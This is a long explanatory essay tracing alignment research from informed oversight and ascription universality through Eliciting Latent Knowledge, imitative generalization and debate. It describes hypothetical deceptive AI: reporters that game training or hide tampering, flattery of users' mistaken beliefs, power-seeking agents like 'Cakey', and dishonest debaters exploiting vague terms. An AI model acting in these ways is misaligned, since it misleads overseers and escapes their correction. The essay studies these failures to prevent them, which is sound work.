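In 2016, Christiano called the requirement informed oversight. An agent takes an action, and an overseer must judge how good it was so that training can reward the agent accordingly. Suppose the agent is meant to paint original pictures. If it copies an obscure painting the overseer has never seen, the overseer will probably give the copy a high score, and training will encourage more copying. Even an overseer that is generally smarter than the agent may make this mistake, because the agent has information about where the picture came from and the overseer sees only the picture.

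The same thing could happen in amplification. The person and the model's copies should together be more capable than the model they are training, but they may not have seen the painting either.

An obvious remedy is to show the overseer how the agent arrived at its action. According to *informed oversight*, a wiki entry on the problem, the overseer could then use all of the agent's information, but only if it understood something about the agent's mental architecture. That understanding is hard to get when the agent is a neural network.

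The requirement was still fairly modest. The overseer could be ignorant of most of what the agent knew, as long as the knowledge it lacked didn't affect how good the action was.

### Matching every belief

In *Towards formalizing universality* (January 2019), Christiano defined a much stronger condition, ascription universality, which an overseer meets, roughly, when it has nothing to learn from the computation it oversees. He thought the safety of amplification largely depended on whether HCH meets this condition.

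The definition compares a question-answering system A, such as an HCH tree or a debate, with a computation C. An observer can easily find out what A believes by asking. But C may not answer questions, so the observer has to interpret what it does. If C plays chess, the observer can assume that it is trying to win and infer which positions it considers good. If C outputs 1 when given the number 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number were composite, the observer can say that C knows 113,327 is prime. This is intuitive but hard to make exact, because 113,327 is prime and "if that number were composite" therefore describes something impossible. Christiano wasn't sure that anyone could give the phrase a precise meaning.

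He required A to do at least as well as every set of beliefs that a reasonable method of interpretation would give C, rather than trying to pick out the one true set of beliefs for each computation. A method is reasonable if it doesn't do the hard thinking itself. He called this condition the most informal part of the definition.

"At least as well" can't mean that A is more accurate about everything, because learning a true fact can make some beliefs less accurate. If somebody draws a heart from a deck of cards and truthfully tells you that it is red, your estimate of the chance that it is a diamond rises from 25 to 50 percent.

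Christiano therefore defined the comparison from the point of view of an observer. Write 𝔼 for the observer's expectations, 𝔼ᴬ for A's and 𝔼ᶜ for C's. A dominates C if

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼ᴬ, 𝔼ᶜ)] = 𝔼[𝔼ᴬ[X] | Φ(𝔼ᴬ, 𝔼ᶜ)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitable fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. Suppose X is 1 if a new photograph shows a dog and 0 if it doesn't. The observer learns that A gives a dog a 70 percent chance and that C gives it 90 percent. If A dominates C, the observer should now also say 70 percent. C's higher figure changes nothing, because A has already taken account of whatever made C so confident.

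No single overseer can dominate every computation, since some computation will always be more sophisticated. The overseer's resources therefore grow with the complexity of the computation C, and A[C] is the overseer with enough resources to handle C. The family of overseers is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every C. Ideally, A[C] would be only slightly more powerful than C. For example, Christiano hoped that an HCH-like system with a budget of kn could dominate any such system with a budget of n, for some constant k greater than 1.

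If a system met this condition, C would have no expected advantage in tricking it. Suppose C proposes a computer design with a hidden backdoor that would let an attacker take over. If the backdoor would work, A[C] should know about it. C might still succeed by luck, perhaps by relying on an assumption that A sensibly rejects but that turns out to be true.

### Problems with the definition

One reader of *Towards formalizing universality* objected that behavior alone never determines what a system believes, because the interpreter has to decide which of its outputs are mistakes. The reply was that this doesn't matter much if A has to beat the beliefs that every reasonable interpretation assigns to the system. Somebody could claim that a program for adding numbers has beliefs about what will please God, but nothing in the program would make those beliefs accurate, so A could easily beat them.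 A would have more trouble with computations that work to make their beliefs accurate.

The dependence on an observer is harder to defend. If the observer has just thought of a random number, A must know that number too, or the equation fails when X is the number. A debate judged by Alice can be universal from Bob's point of view only if Bob thinks Alice knows everything he knows. Christiano acknowledged this flaw and hoped a better definition would rely on justified belief instead, but he had no idea how to define that. He noted that philosophers had long worked on similar problems without getting far enough for his purposes.

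The condition is also extremely demanding. Suppose a search through many programs finds one that predicts events in a room very accurately by simulating every atom, and that Alice and Bob are in the room. The program has no variable for either of them, but anyone who knew how to read the simulation could learn a lot about both. Christiano provisionally counted this as a set of beliefs about Alice and Bob, so an overseer has to find a "bridging" hypothesis that connects patterns of atoms to people. He hoped this wouldn't be much harder than finding the program, since a simulation that explains facts about people must already contain part of the connection.

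Christiano didn't think any practical version of debate or HCH he could describe was plausibly universal without an additional mechanism. Even if an ideal HCH tree were universal, a real overseer would still need access to what the model had learned, perhaps by training alongside it or using tools that reveal its internal workings.

### What Alice is thinking

*Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) shifted the focus from the overseer to the information. Suppose a model is very good at predicting what Alice will say next. It may do this by representing her thoughts in detail, but that doesn't mean it can answer "What is Alice thinking?" Training can check the model's predictions against what Alice says, but it has no such check for a description of her thoughts.

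Information is accessible, in Christiano's sense, if people can get it in one of two ways:

- **Checking.** People can test it at least once during training, using other accessible information.
- **Transfer.** The simplest model that provides some accessible information also happens to provide this information.

All other information is inaccessible. For example, people can check what a bank statement says but may not be able to check how much money is in the account, and they can check whether an argument is convincing but perhaps not whether it is correct. Predictions about next year are a borderline case. Nobody can check them in time, but a model that has learned to predict tomorrow might also be right about next year. Christiano called this transfer "kind of dicey" and didn't know whether long-term predictions were accessible.

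If developers train the model only to say plausible and consistent things about Alice's thoughts, it could learn an "instrumental policy" instead of the honest one they hope will be easiest to learn. When somebody asks whether Alice is happy, the instrumental policy predicts which answer will score best in training and gives that answer. A weak model would do this badly because it wouldn't understand the training process well enough. But once a model can predict its trainers' reactions, the instrumental policy should score at least as well as honesty. It may also be simpler, since an honest model needs an extra mechanism to put what it has learned about Alice into words.

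The honest model closely resembles the direct translator in ELK. The instrumental policy closely resembles the human simulator, except that it gives answers meant to score well, while the human simulator gives the answers a person would believe.

### From missing information to risk

A model that can't describe Alice's thoughts isn't dangerous for that reason alone. Christiano argued that inaccessible information becomes a safety problem if three things are true:

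1. People care about inaccessible facts.
2. Systems that can't use such facts lose to systems that can.
3. Some systems can use such facts to gain influence for ends of their own.

The first claim is fairly easy to accept. People want others to be happy, and not just to appear happy on camera.

For the second, Christiano imagined a company that makes every decision by testing which option improves some easily measured number. The company would use up everything it couldn't measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, it would lose its customers' goodwill, and it would get into trouble with regulators. He worried that people who could ask their AI systems only about accessible quantities would be in the same position. Real companies avoid this partly because their engineers notice the code getting worse and tell somebody. An AI system might also have this information, but nobody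 would know how to train the system to report it.

The third claim is that a system can be dangerous if any long-term goal is accessible to it, while safety requires access to whether a plan leads to human flourishing. Suppose developers reward a system for what happens over the next 50 minutes, and it generalizes to pursuing reward over the next 50 years. It could then use everything it has learned, including facts it can't or won't report, to gain and keep resources. People might have an equally capable system of their own, and some plan might serve their goals just as well. But they couldn't pick out that plan if "this plan leads to human flourishing" is inaccessible, whereas a system whose goal is to make paperclips may have no trouble finding a plan that leads to paperclips.

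The third claim is the least certain. It seems to rely on the same unreliable transfer from short to long periods, and if that transfer usually fails, a system might not pursue any coherent goal over 50 years. Christiano answered that models will do something when they are far outside their training, and that a model with the machinery for long-term planning will probably use it somehow. This is a reasonable guess about how future systems will generalize. He left aside whether anyone would build such systems and how bad the results would be.

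He also doubted that amplification or debate could solve the problem alone. Some of what a model learns would never come up in the amplified person's reasoning, so distillation couldn't pass it on.

### From understanding to telling

Six months later, the post on obfuscated arguments brought these ideas together. Barnes and Christiano say that a key step for alignment is to make sure that models "honestly tell us everything they know", which they admit is vague. In their more concrete version, a model that recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences should also report those consequences. They cite ascription universality for a definition of what a model knows and "Inaccessible information" for the connection with safety, so the link to the earlier work is explicit.

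The argument for this requirement depends on the distinction between misalignment and incompetence. An incompetent model may cause a disaster it didn't foresee, and nothing it could report would have prevented this. A misaligned model foresees the result and knows that people won't like it. If its supervisors knew everything it knew, they would foresee the result too and could train it not to make such plans.

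Under ascription universality, the overseer had to be able to work out whatever the model had worked out. Barnes and Christiano shifted part of that burden to the training method. They wanted a mechanism that favors the correct answer whenever the model can find it efficiently, using a manageable number of human judgments and a reasonable amount of computation. They had hoped debate would be such a mechanism until they encountered obfuscated arguments.

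### The ELK version

The ELK report, a year later, states the problem formally. It starts with a model and a training method that developers would use if they weren't worried about safety. A solution has to supply a modified model that can also answer questions in ordinary language, and a modified training method that uses a similar amount of computation. The new model must run about as fast as the old one and do about as well at the original task. Most importantly, it must never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another answer. "Knows" is the one word in the problem statement that the report deliberately leaves informal.

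The solution has to be competitive. Earlier work had similar limits, since A[C] was supposed to be only slightly more powerful than C, and the debate work aimed at a reasonable amount of computation. But ELK makes the limit a test, and a method that got honest answers by making the model a thousand times slower would fail it, because somebody would have a strong incentive to use the original model instead.

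The larger change is that Christiano and colleagues gave up on defining knowledge. Instead, they propose a training method, look for a case where it would lead to a bad answer, and ask whether the model knew better. Every method they had considered failed in cases where the model obviously knew better. A method that failed only where this was debatable would already be a lot of progress.

The examples changed along with the definition. In 2020, the standard question was what Alice was thinking, which is hard even for Alice to determine. In the ELK report, the question is whether a diamond is still in a vault.

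### Narrow elicitation

ELK is also limited to what the report calls narrow elicitation. This means getting answers to questions that people already understand, when the right answer would be obvious to anyone who knew what was going on. The model doesn't have to teach people new concepts. If something happens that they have no way to ask about, the model may describe it as chance.

Christiano and his coauthors illustrate this with Bob, whose brain contains tiny machines. Alice asks him for a random number from 1 to 10, and he says 7 because a machine changed the electrical field around one of his neurons. If someone asks the AI why Bob said 7, "randomness" is an acceptable answer. People don't expect further explanation of such a choice, and to them the machines are just one more detail about neurons that they don't understand.

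Suppose Alice asks Bob for the capital of France, and he says Paris. People would ordinarily say that he learned it at some point and is answering honestly. That explanation is false if a machine has replaced the part of his brain that remembers such things, and is working out the answer and making him say it. The AI doesn't have to explain the machine, but it mustn't give the ordinary explanation when it's wrong.

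Narrow elicitation is a much weaker demand than ascription universality. A universal overseer would know about the machines in both cases if the model did. With narrow elicitation, people have to ask the right question, and the answer can leave out anything they have no concept for. Christiano and colleagues accept that a solution could miss subtle manipulation, because it can't distinguish background noise from a clever plan that people don't understand.

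"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" still sees a good chance that narrow elicitation is enough. If an AI keeps people safe, they can leave harder questions to their future selves, as in the chain of delegates. And if it ever becomes a borderline question whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. This argument works for sudden disasters but is less convincing for slow changes in which every step looks normal.

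### When a model knows something

The ELK report gives seven signs that a model knew a better answer than it gave, but doesn't define what knowing means. Suppose a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and then takes the diamond. The predictor correctly forecasts that the video will still show a diamond, but the reporter says nobody has tampered with the camera.

| Sign that the model knew better | The tampered camera |
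|---|---|
| The question is clearly about something in the real world | Somebody put a picture in front of the camera, or nobody did |
| The given answer and the better answer are very different | "No" and "yes" |
| The thing has observable effects that people roughly understand | People know that a blocked camera stops showing the room |
| The model understands how people use the words, and answers correctly when they can tell what happened | It reports obvious tampering |
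| The thing affects which outputs do well in training | The right forecast depends on whether the camera still shows the room |
| Some feature of the model's computation tracks the thing, and the model does better because of it | Something in the predictor changes when there is tampering, which improves the forecast |
| Because of that feature, the output in this case does much better than it would if the given answer were true | Without the picture, the camera would have shown an empty pedestal, and the forecast would have been wrong |

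All seven signs are present, so it seems right to say that the model knew about the tampering. The last three matter most because they require the model to use the information to make better predictions, rather than merely contain it, as a recording of a conversation contains a secret.

The last sign depends on how the question is worded. Suppose the reporter says instead that the diamond is still in the vault. If the thief had never come, that answer would have been true, but the camera would still have shown a diamond and the forecast would have been just as good. The last sign is then missing, although the model has the same information as before. The prime number example was also weak because it required imagining what would have happened otherwise, and the ELK report doesn't remove this difficulty. But Christiano and colleagues don't treat the signs as necessary conditions, and they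 say that the final decision rests on human judgment.

That judgment becomes difficult in one of their borderline cases, where an AI represents flu as caused by viruses while its overseers believe it comes from miasma, or bad air. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and the overseers ask whether there was miasma in the room. The AI may understand very well how the infection spread, but the first sign is missing because it isn't clear that the question is about anything real.

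Christiano and his coauthors would prefer the answer "yes", because something real does make people who share a room fall ill together, and "miasma" is the overseers' word for it. If a terrorist had found the guest list and poisoned all ten people, the answer should be "no", even though the overseers would see the same pattern of illness. But Christiano and his coauthors wouldn't count a wrong answer about miasma as a failure of a training method, since deciding what the overseers mean is a problem for philosophy rather than machine learning.

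It seems wrong to say that this AI knows there was miasma in the room. In one case it knows that the guests caught something from each other, and in the other it knows that somebody poisoned them. The overseers understand poisoning, so if they ask whether anybody poisoned the guests, an AI that knows that somebody did and says "no" has failed even by the narrow standard. Ascription universality would require more, because an overseer that still believed in bad air would know less than the AI about how to prevent the next outbreak.

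## What remains unsolved if amplification works

Christiano and colleagues argue that amplification and debate can't supply even narrow elicitation, which requires much less of an overseer than ascription universality did. They set aside obfuscated arguments and the other known problems with amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling, and assume that these methods will produce AI assistants that honestly describe what they find, as well as they can in the time they have. A person with such assistants could still train a reporter that doesn't reveal a theft from the SmartVault. Christiano had spent some time looking for obstacles to amplification and debate, and by 2021 he thought the most severe were those that remained under these optimistic assumptions.

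### The builder and the breaker

The argument takes the form of a game on paper between a builder, who proposes ways to train an honest reporter, and a breaker, who looks for situations in which they would fail. A round goes like this:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works inside and how people answer the training questions.
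3. The builder says which reporter training should find in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training might find instead.
5. The builder tries to show that the breaker's story is implausible, often by asking for more details until two of them conflict.

If the builder succeeds, the breaker needs a new story; otherwise the builder needs a new strategy. In the first round of the SmartVault example, the builder trained the reporter on easy questions, and the breaker responded with the human simulator.

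The breaker's story can be very unlikely. Christiano and colleagues don't expect real neural networks to reason with one neat Bayes net, but a network could work that way, and they think a good training strategy should still work if it did. But the bad reporter has to be one that training could plausibly find. A reporter that tells the truth except in 2022, when it answers every question with "banana", doesn't count, because ordinary methods for keeping a network simple would probably rule it out. The bad reporter also has to get a straightforward question clearly wrong even though the predictor has the answer.

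The game can end with a strategy that nobody can break, which is then ready for experiments, or with a story that defeats every strategy and makes people doubt that ELK is possible. The game is less rigorous than a mathematical proof because the players have to agree on what is plausible, but it is fast because they can reject many ideas on paper in the time it would take to test one.

### Is the worst case the right standard?

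Christiano and colleagues want a strategy that works however the predictor turns out to think. They worry that a method that depends on people outsmarting an AI will stop working soon after AI systems pass human ability, with little warning and little time to replace it.

The ELK report partly accepts the objection that a method that fails only in a far-fetched story may work well in practice. One appendix considers what to do if somebody handed over a powerful AI with very little time to prepare. Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters in different ways and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that goes wrong will probably say what a person would have said, so an alarming answer that no person would have given deserves attention even if only one reporter gives it.

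"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" favours pushing amplification and debate as far as possible to help the people labelling the data, and says this might well catch many bad reporters. So its argument shows that amplification can't guarantee an honest reporter, but not that it would be useless. Looking for the worst case seems a good way to find problems with a method, but less useful for choosing between methods that all have problems.

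Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50 percent.

### Letting a person run the vault

The human simulator passes training because all the labels come from people who only watched the video. In the builder's first improvement, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the result, knowing what really happened.

Suppose there are 100 methods of hacking the camera that a person could think of. The operator thinks of methods 7, 9 and 42, and uses method 9. An observer thinks of methods 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody has touched the camera. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong and the direct translator gets it right, so training now favors the direct translator.

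The breaker replies with a more careful human simulator, which checks for all 100 hacks. It is limited to human knowledge but makes the best possible use of it, so it detects hack number 9. It misses a hack only when the predictor has missed it too. The direct translator is then also wrong, so the two reporters again perform equally well.

They give different answers once the AI runs the vault. The AI might use a fact about transistors that no person knows to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. This isn't one of the 100 hacks, so the careful human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

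### Assistants that do science

If people don't know enough about transistors, AI assistants trained by amplification or debate could help them learn by proposing theories, running experiments and explaining the results. A person who had learned this would then operate the vault and label what happened. The careful human simulator would fail on any trick that relied on the new knowledge.

The breaker's next reporter checks just as carefully, but it uses everything that people and their assistants have learned. To expose this reporter, people would need to learn everything relevant that the predictor has learned, which the breaker says might take far too many resources. The predictor learns through gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, which makes a huge number of small adjustments that each improve the predictions slightly and that nobody has to understand. Science,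 in the broad sense that Christiano and colleagues use here, changes people's beliefs through steps they understand. The researchers see no reason to expect the two processes to learn the same things with the same resources.

Their example is protein folding. AlphaFold is an AI system that predicts the shape of a protein. A system that could also explain why the protein folds that way might cost much more to train than a better version of AlphaFold. The best way to study biology might eventually be to train networks that predict it very well but that nobody understands.

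In the breaker's new story, the budget runs out before the assistants discover the fact about transistors. This differs from the obfuscated arguments problem because nobody makes a bad argument and the assistants hide nothing.

The breaker hasn't proved that science takes more resources than gradient descent. Christiano and colleagues call the story plausible, and say the builder could still win by arguing convincingly that groups of people can learn anything gradient descent can. For that to help, the people would have to learn it with similar resources. This is essentially the factored cognition hypothesis with a limit on resources, which amplification always needed to be competitive. So the report grants that the assistants are honest but not that they can learn as efficiently as gradient descent, which falls short of granting that amplification works as its supporters hoped.

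### Must a solution be competitive?

In August 2022, a reader of the ELK report was surprised to find that its only real argument against debate and amplification was their cost. *Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate IDA* illustrates the point with a story about a SmartVault owner who returns from a trip to find the diamond gone and the vault's mechanical arm holding a photograph in front of the camera. The owner's friends had recommended a vault based on debate, but it cost five times as much. A cheap vault that doesn't work is useless to someone guarding a diamond, and it doesn't matter if a neighbor gets a better one sooner.

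The post suggests two ways to use debate properly. The developers could give the reporter whatever resources it needs to keep up with the predictor, or they could have the AI systems debate the vault's actions so that a human judge hears the arguments before choosing a plan.

Both would probably make the vault safer. But a vault that acts only after a debate can use only plans that the debaters can justify, and Christiano and colleagues worry about a world in which plans that nobody can follow work much better. They expect that somebody there would run the more powerful system even at significant risk, so they insist on an honest version that needs few extra resources.

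The strength of this reply depends on the size of the gap. Developers might well accept a system that cost five times as much, especially if the law required it. But if people and their assistants needed a thousand years to learn what a network learns in a few months of training, no law could make that practical. The ELK report doesn't estimate the gap, which probably varies a lot between subjects.

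### Imitative generalization

The builder's next strategy is to use something as efficient as gradient descent to improve what people believe, and Christiano proposed imitative generalization as a way to do this. *Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) starts with a set D of past questions with known answers and a set D* of new questions that people want answered. D might contain forecasts from the last few years, and D* questions about the coming years. Developers would normally train a network on D and use it on D*. But if the new questions differ from the old ones, the network may extend the pattern in a way that no sensible person would.

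If D were short, a person could read it, learn from it and answer a random sample of the new questions, D*. A network could learn to imitate those answers and then answer the rest. It would only have to handle questions like the ones it was trained on, because the person would already have generalized from D to D*.

Nobody can read billions of examples, so Christiano suggests searching for a few pages of background beliefs, Z, that a person could use instead. The search looks for the Z with the highest value of

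log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),

where the sum covers every question x and known answer y in D. Prior(Z) is how probable a person thinks Z is without looking at the data. P(y | x, Z) is the probability that a person who takes Z as true would give to the answer y. A good Z therefore has to be believable, and it has to help people get the known answers right. Nobody has to think about more than one example at a time.

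Barnes explains the method with photographs of dogs in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. In the labelled photographs, every husky is standing on snow. In the new ones, some are on grass. The people helping with the task know what dogs are but can't name the breeds. An ordinary network might learn that a dog is a husky if the bottom half of the picture is mostly white, which works just as well on the labelled photographs as looking for a large, fluffy dog that resembles a wolf. Imitative generalization would go like this:

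1. People compare sets of written instructions and say which is more plausible. A model learns to predict their judgments.
2. People look at a photograph along with some instructions and judge how likely each breed is. Another model learns to predict these judgments.
3. A search uses both models to find the instructions with the best total score. People keep judging new candidates as the search goes on, so that the models don't have to guess about instructions unlike any they have seen.
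4. People use the winning instructions to label a sample of the new photographs, and a final model learns to imitate them.

The two parts of the score, the prior and the fit to the data, can favor different explanations. Suppose people give the wolf description a prior probability of 1 in 100 and the snow rule 1 in a million. If both fit the labelled photographs equally well, the wolf description wins because its prior is 10,000 times higher. But suppose there are 1,000 photographs, and people give the correct label a probability of 90 percent when using the snow rule and 89 percent when using the wolf description. Over all the photographs, this difference multiplies to a factor of about 71,000, and the snow rule wins. The human judgment in the prior can decide between explanations that fit about equally well, but a large set of data can easily outweigh it.

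As Barnes says, nobody would do this for dogs, because giving people a guide to the breeds would be easier. The method is for subjects where no guide exists and people couldn't work one out from the examples.

It also leaves room for rare failures. Daniel Kokotajlo, a commenter on Christiano's post, imagined a model that learns from N human answers and then answers 10N more questions. Its policy gives a catastrophic answer once in every 10N questions on average. Such a model has about a 90 percent chance of behaving well throughout training and a 63 percent chance of causing at least one catastrophe afterwards. Christiano agreed that his proposal only made answers good on average and that something else would have to deal with rare failures. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later review of the idea, similarly finds no strong argument against the possibility that the final model imitates people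 only to gain power.

### When Z is too long to read

A few pages can't hold everything that a large network knows. Christiano therefore let Z grow into something like a library and proposed that people use amplification or debate to consult it. Two models could debate what to predict about x if everything in the library were true, quoting the few passages that mattered so that the judge could ignore the rest. If the library was too large to write down, another model could produce any part of it on request, starting with a simple summary and expanding it one level at a time.

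Amplification originally had to produce the knowledge itself, but in imitative generalization the search finds the knowledge and amplification only has to help people use it. A month earlier, Christiano had described the problem that some of what a model learns would never come up in an amplified person's reasoning. He thought imitative generalization might solve this problem, and he was more optimistic about amplification and debate as a result.

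In return, the proposal requires them to judge how plausible an enormous Z is, as well as answer questions with it. The whole search also has to be nearly as easy as training an ordinary network on D, or the method won't be competitive.

### Why nobody has made it work

Barnes describes imitative generalization as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. In April 2021, Barnes told Filan that the researchers had no version in mind that seemed likely to work, only completely impractical ones that would do roughly the right thing.

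The main difficulty is deciding what form Z should take. Ordinary text is easy to read but hard to search, because gradient descent can't adjust a sentence in small steps as it does the numbers in a network. Much knowledge is also hard to put into words. People would probably learn to recognize dog breeds more easily from a few pictures than from a written description, and it is much less clear how to write instructions for predicting how a protein folds.

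*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* also considers making Z a neural network with notes attached, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". A blind person could then sort photographs of dogs by using the network's outputs for floppy ears and fluffy coats, without calculating anything from pixels. But if a note wrongly attaches "husky" to a part of the network that detects snow, the predictions on the labelled photographs will be just as good. A person might notice that snow alone can trigger the "husky" signal and reject the notes as implausible. This works only if the person can follow what the network is doing, which is hard with real networks.

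In a later comment on his post, Christiano wrote that a competitive Z would probably resemble the weights of a neural network, and that finding a Z that people could reason with might in some sense be the original problem again.

Judging how plausible a large Z is as a whole may be just as hard. *Notes on Learning the Prior* considers a Z made of many separate statements. If there are 1,000 independent statements and each is 99 percent likely, the chance that they are all true is about 0.004 percent. If they must be all true or all false together, the chance is 99 percent. So people need to know how the statements depend on each other, but they can think about only a few statements at once.

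Judging a few statements at a time isn't enough in general. The review shows this with a four-sided die and the statements "the result is 1 or 2", "the result is 1 or 3" and "the result is 1 or 4". Any two of them are true together a quarter of the time, and so are all three. If the last statement is instead "the result is 2 or 3", any two are still true together a quarter of the time, but all three never are. A dishonest debater could therefore give a judge the correct probability for every pair and still mislead them about the whole set. Sorting the statements into separate groups may not work either. Irving pointed out that a language model can move from a sentence about huskies to one about ripe tomatoes through many tiny changes, with no natural place to divide one group from the next.

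Biddulph and colleagues (2026) recently tried something similar in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*. They improved a language model's performance by rewriting its instructions instead of changing its weights. In one test, the model got a higher reward for agreeing with the mistaken beliefs of simulated users who tended to trust AI advice. The best instructions explained in plain English how to recognize these users and told the model to confirm their suspicions. Another model could then delete that part. In two of the three settings, however, no set of instructions earned as much reward as ordinary reinforcement learning.

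One commenter saw big similarities to imitative generalization and knew of no experiments on the idea itself. The similarity is partial, since no human prior guided the search. But we would expect the lower scores if some useful knowledge is hard to put into words. Biddulph and colleagues consider this possible, but they also think the method could be improved a lot.

### Ontology mismatch

Christiano and colleagues again assume that the technical difficulties can be overcome. In their scenario, the search finds the best Z possible within the predictor's training budget. A person adopts Z, uses it to operate the vault and labels the results. Z might well include the fact about transistors, so a reporter limited to what science could discover on the same budget would now give wrong answers in training.

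The breaker replies that the best Z may no longer contain a diamond. It might predict the video extremely well from a vast number of variables, none of which stands for anything people have a word for. A person who adopted this Z could predict every pixel and still not know whether the diamond was there. Even worse, Z might keep the word "diamond" but change what it refers to without anyone noticing. People would presumably give a strange Z a low prior, but as with the snow rule, a slightly better fit to enough data would outweigh that prior.

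This problem is known as ontology mismatch. The simplest example is an AI that tracks atoms where people see solid objects, but Christiano and colleagues don't think this simple case is very likely. An AI might also predict events from general principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about models whose thinking is too messy to describe in either of these ways. When they wrote in 2021, researchers could recognize some of what went on inside a large language model, but much of it was unclear. It was hard to tell whether a model's words expressed what it had worked out or only predicted what a person would say.

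According to the report, Christiano started from the fear that gradient descent would produce a capable agent with its own goals, and he hoped to use imitative generalization to learn what the agent knew without creating the agent. But suppose the agent's goal is simple in its own terms, such as getting certain camera readings. People who had all its knowledge in those terms still couldn't use that knowledge for their own purposes or tell whether one of the agent's plans was dangerous. Matching the agent's terms to human ones, which the report calls ontology identification, "emerged as the most obvious core difficulty for this approach". Christiano had proposed imitative generalization to fill a gap in amplification, so at least this part of ELK is directly connected to the earlier work.

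Ontology identification may not have been the largest part of the difficulty that remained in ELK. Christiano and colleagues didn't know whether it made up 50 percent or 5 percent.

### Recognizing the right translation

The builder can reply that people don't have to discover the predictor's knowledge from scratch, because they can study the predictor. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens who are simulating our universe and give us the code, enough computing power to run it and a program that turns the results into video. Discovering the rules of the simulation without this help might have taken people tens of thousands of years. With it, they could watch themselves walking around in the video while they traced what the code was doing. Perhaps after only a few years, somebody would find the right match between the code and ordinary objects, and it might be so obvious that everything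 would "click into place".

An appendix to the ELK report has a small, exact example of such a match. It uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbors are alive. The imaginary people in this world see only the number of living cells in large blocks, and from these numbers they have learned to recognize several kinds of object. Objects of type D have size 5 and move diagonally. The predictor tracks every cell but has no concept of objects. Anyone who knows the game can guess that D is a glider, a well-known pattern of five living cells that travels diagonally. The guess is easy to check, so in this case people can recognize the right translation when they find it.

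A wrong translation might seem right too. The human simulator always describes a world that makes sense to people, and it may even seem more convincing than the direct translator, which sometimes has to report that a diamond in plain view isn't there. This is a good reason for Christiano and colleagues to ask for a procedure that an amplification tree could follow, at least in principle, to show that a translation is right. They could then use this procedure to train the reporter.

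Another approach is to reward reporters for being simple. The direct translator needs a dictionary from the predictor's terms to human ones, whereas the human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. But the dictionary grows with the predictor. In the Game of Life, it has to list every cell in the pattern for each object. If the objects people knew contained millions of cells, the list might be longer than a description of how people think the objects behave, and rewarding simplicity would then select the human simulator.

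Rewarding speed has a similar weakness. In a predictor with 10¹³ variables, finding the answer to one question could take longer than imitating a person's reasoning about it. Christiano and colleagues were less sure of this counterexample and thought a clever enough set of training questions might make honesty the faster policy. They hoped to strengthen the idea by also penalizing answers that were inconsistent across many cases.

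### Amplification in the cake plan

Christiano and colleagues argue that amplification can't solve ELK, but they use it in most of the other steps of their plan. The plan aims to get Cakey's baking skills without training Cakey, an imaginary AI that seizes power to get top ratings.

| Step | Method |
|---|---|
| Find instructions that let a person with AI assistance bake cakes as good as Cakey's | Imitative generalization and amplification |
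| Translate the knowledge behind the instructions into human terms | ELK |
| Have the assisted person score possible futures | Amplification |
| Train a new AI on the scores | Distillation into a model that supplies the reward |

Without ELK, the most helpful instruction might be to run a certain physics simulation. The person could follow it and bake a perfect cake without knowing whether anyone would survive the plan.

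Debate could also help the person compare futures, and this use shows why the plan needs ELK. Suppose two AI systems debate which of two people, each living in a different possible future, should make decisions on the person's behalf. Eventually they will disagree about a plain fact, such as whether one of these people has been hurt. In an ordinary debate, the judge can check the last disputed claim. Nobody can check a fact about an imagined future, so the debaters have to ask the predictor, and the answer settles the dispute only if the reporter is honest.

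The plan isn't specific to the cake example, so it should work for any AI that developers would otherwise reward for the results of its actions. Christiano and colleagues had looked at many of the obvious ways each step might fail and believed that ELK contained much of the difficulty. They may have underestimated the difficulty of the first step, because nobody has a working version of imitative generalization either.

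The last step could also fail, because the new AI might earn high scores throughout training and then seek power once people start to use it. Christiano and colleagues hope that a solution to ELK would help, because both problems require a way to prefer an honest model over a dishonest one with the same training score.

Christiano and his coauthors also turn to imitative generalization for predictors that train smaller models while making a forecast. Such an inner model might contain knowledge that the rest of the predictor lacks, so people would need an honest reporter for it as well. They suggest searching for a description of the inner model that people can use, then applying ELK to that model directly. They left the details for later because they didn't yet have an ELK method to apply.

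## Adversarial questioning, from cross-examination to consistency checks

A dishonest debater and a human simulator can each find an answer that suits the question at hand, but answers made up one at a time may be inconsistent. In 2019, Barnes and colleagues added cross-examination to the rules of debate to exploit this weakness in dishonest debaters. Two years later, the ELK report proposed exploiting it in human simulators by penalizing reporters whose answers conflict across different situations.

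### Deciding later what a word meant

In the physics debates, each argument was limited to 250 characters, which is too few to define an unfamiliar concept exactly. A dishonest debater could use a vague term and decide what it meant after seeing the objection.

The simplest example from Barnes and colleagues is about counting primes. There are eight primes up to 20, but Alice says there are nine. After one split, the dispute is about the numbers up to 10, where Alice says there are five primes and Bob says four. Alice supports her count with two claims:

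1. There are three primes between 0 and 5.
2. There are two primes between 5 and 10.

The problem is in the second claim. The first is true if the range includes 5, since the primes are then 2, 3 and 5.

| "Between 5 and 10" means | Is the second claim true? | Do the two claims give a total of five? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 | Yes (5 and 7) | No, they count 5 twice |
| 6 to 10 | No (only 7) | Yes |

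If Bob attacks the second claim, Alice can say that the range starts at 5. If he attacks the total, she can say that it starts at 6. Her argument fails somewhere under either meaning, but she doesn't have to choose one until she knows where he is attacking.

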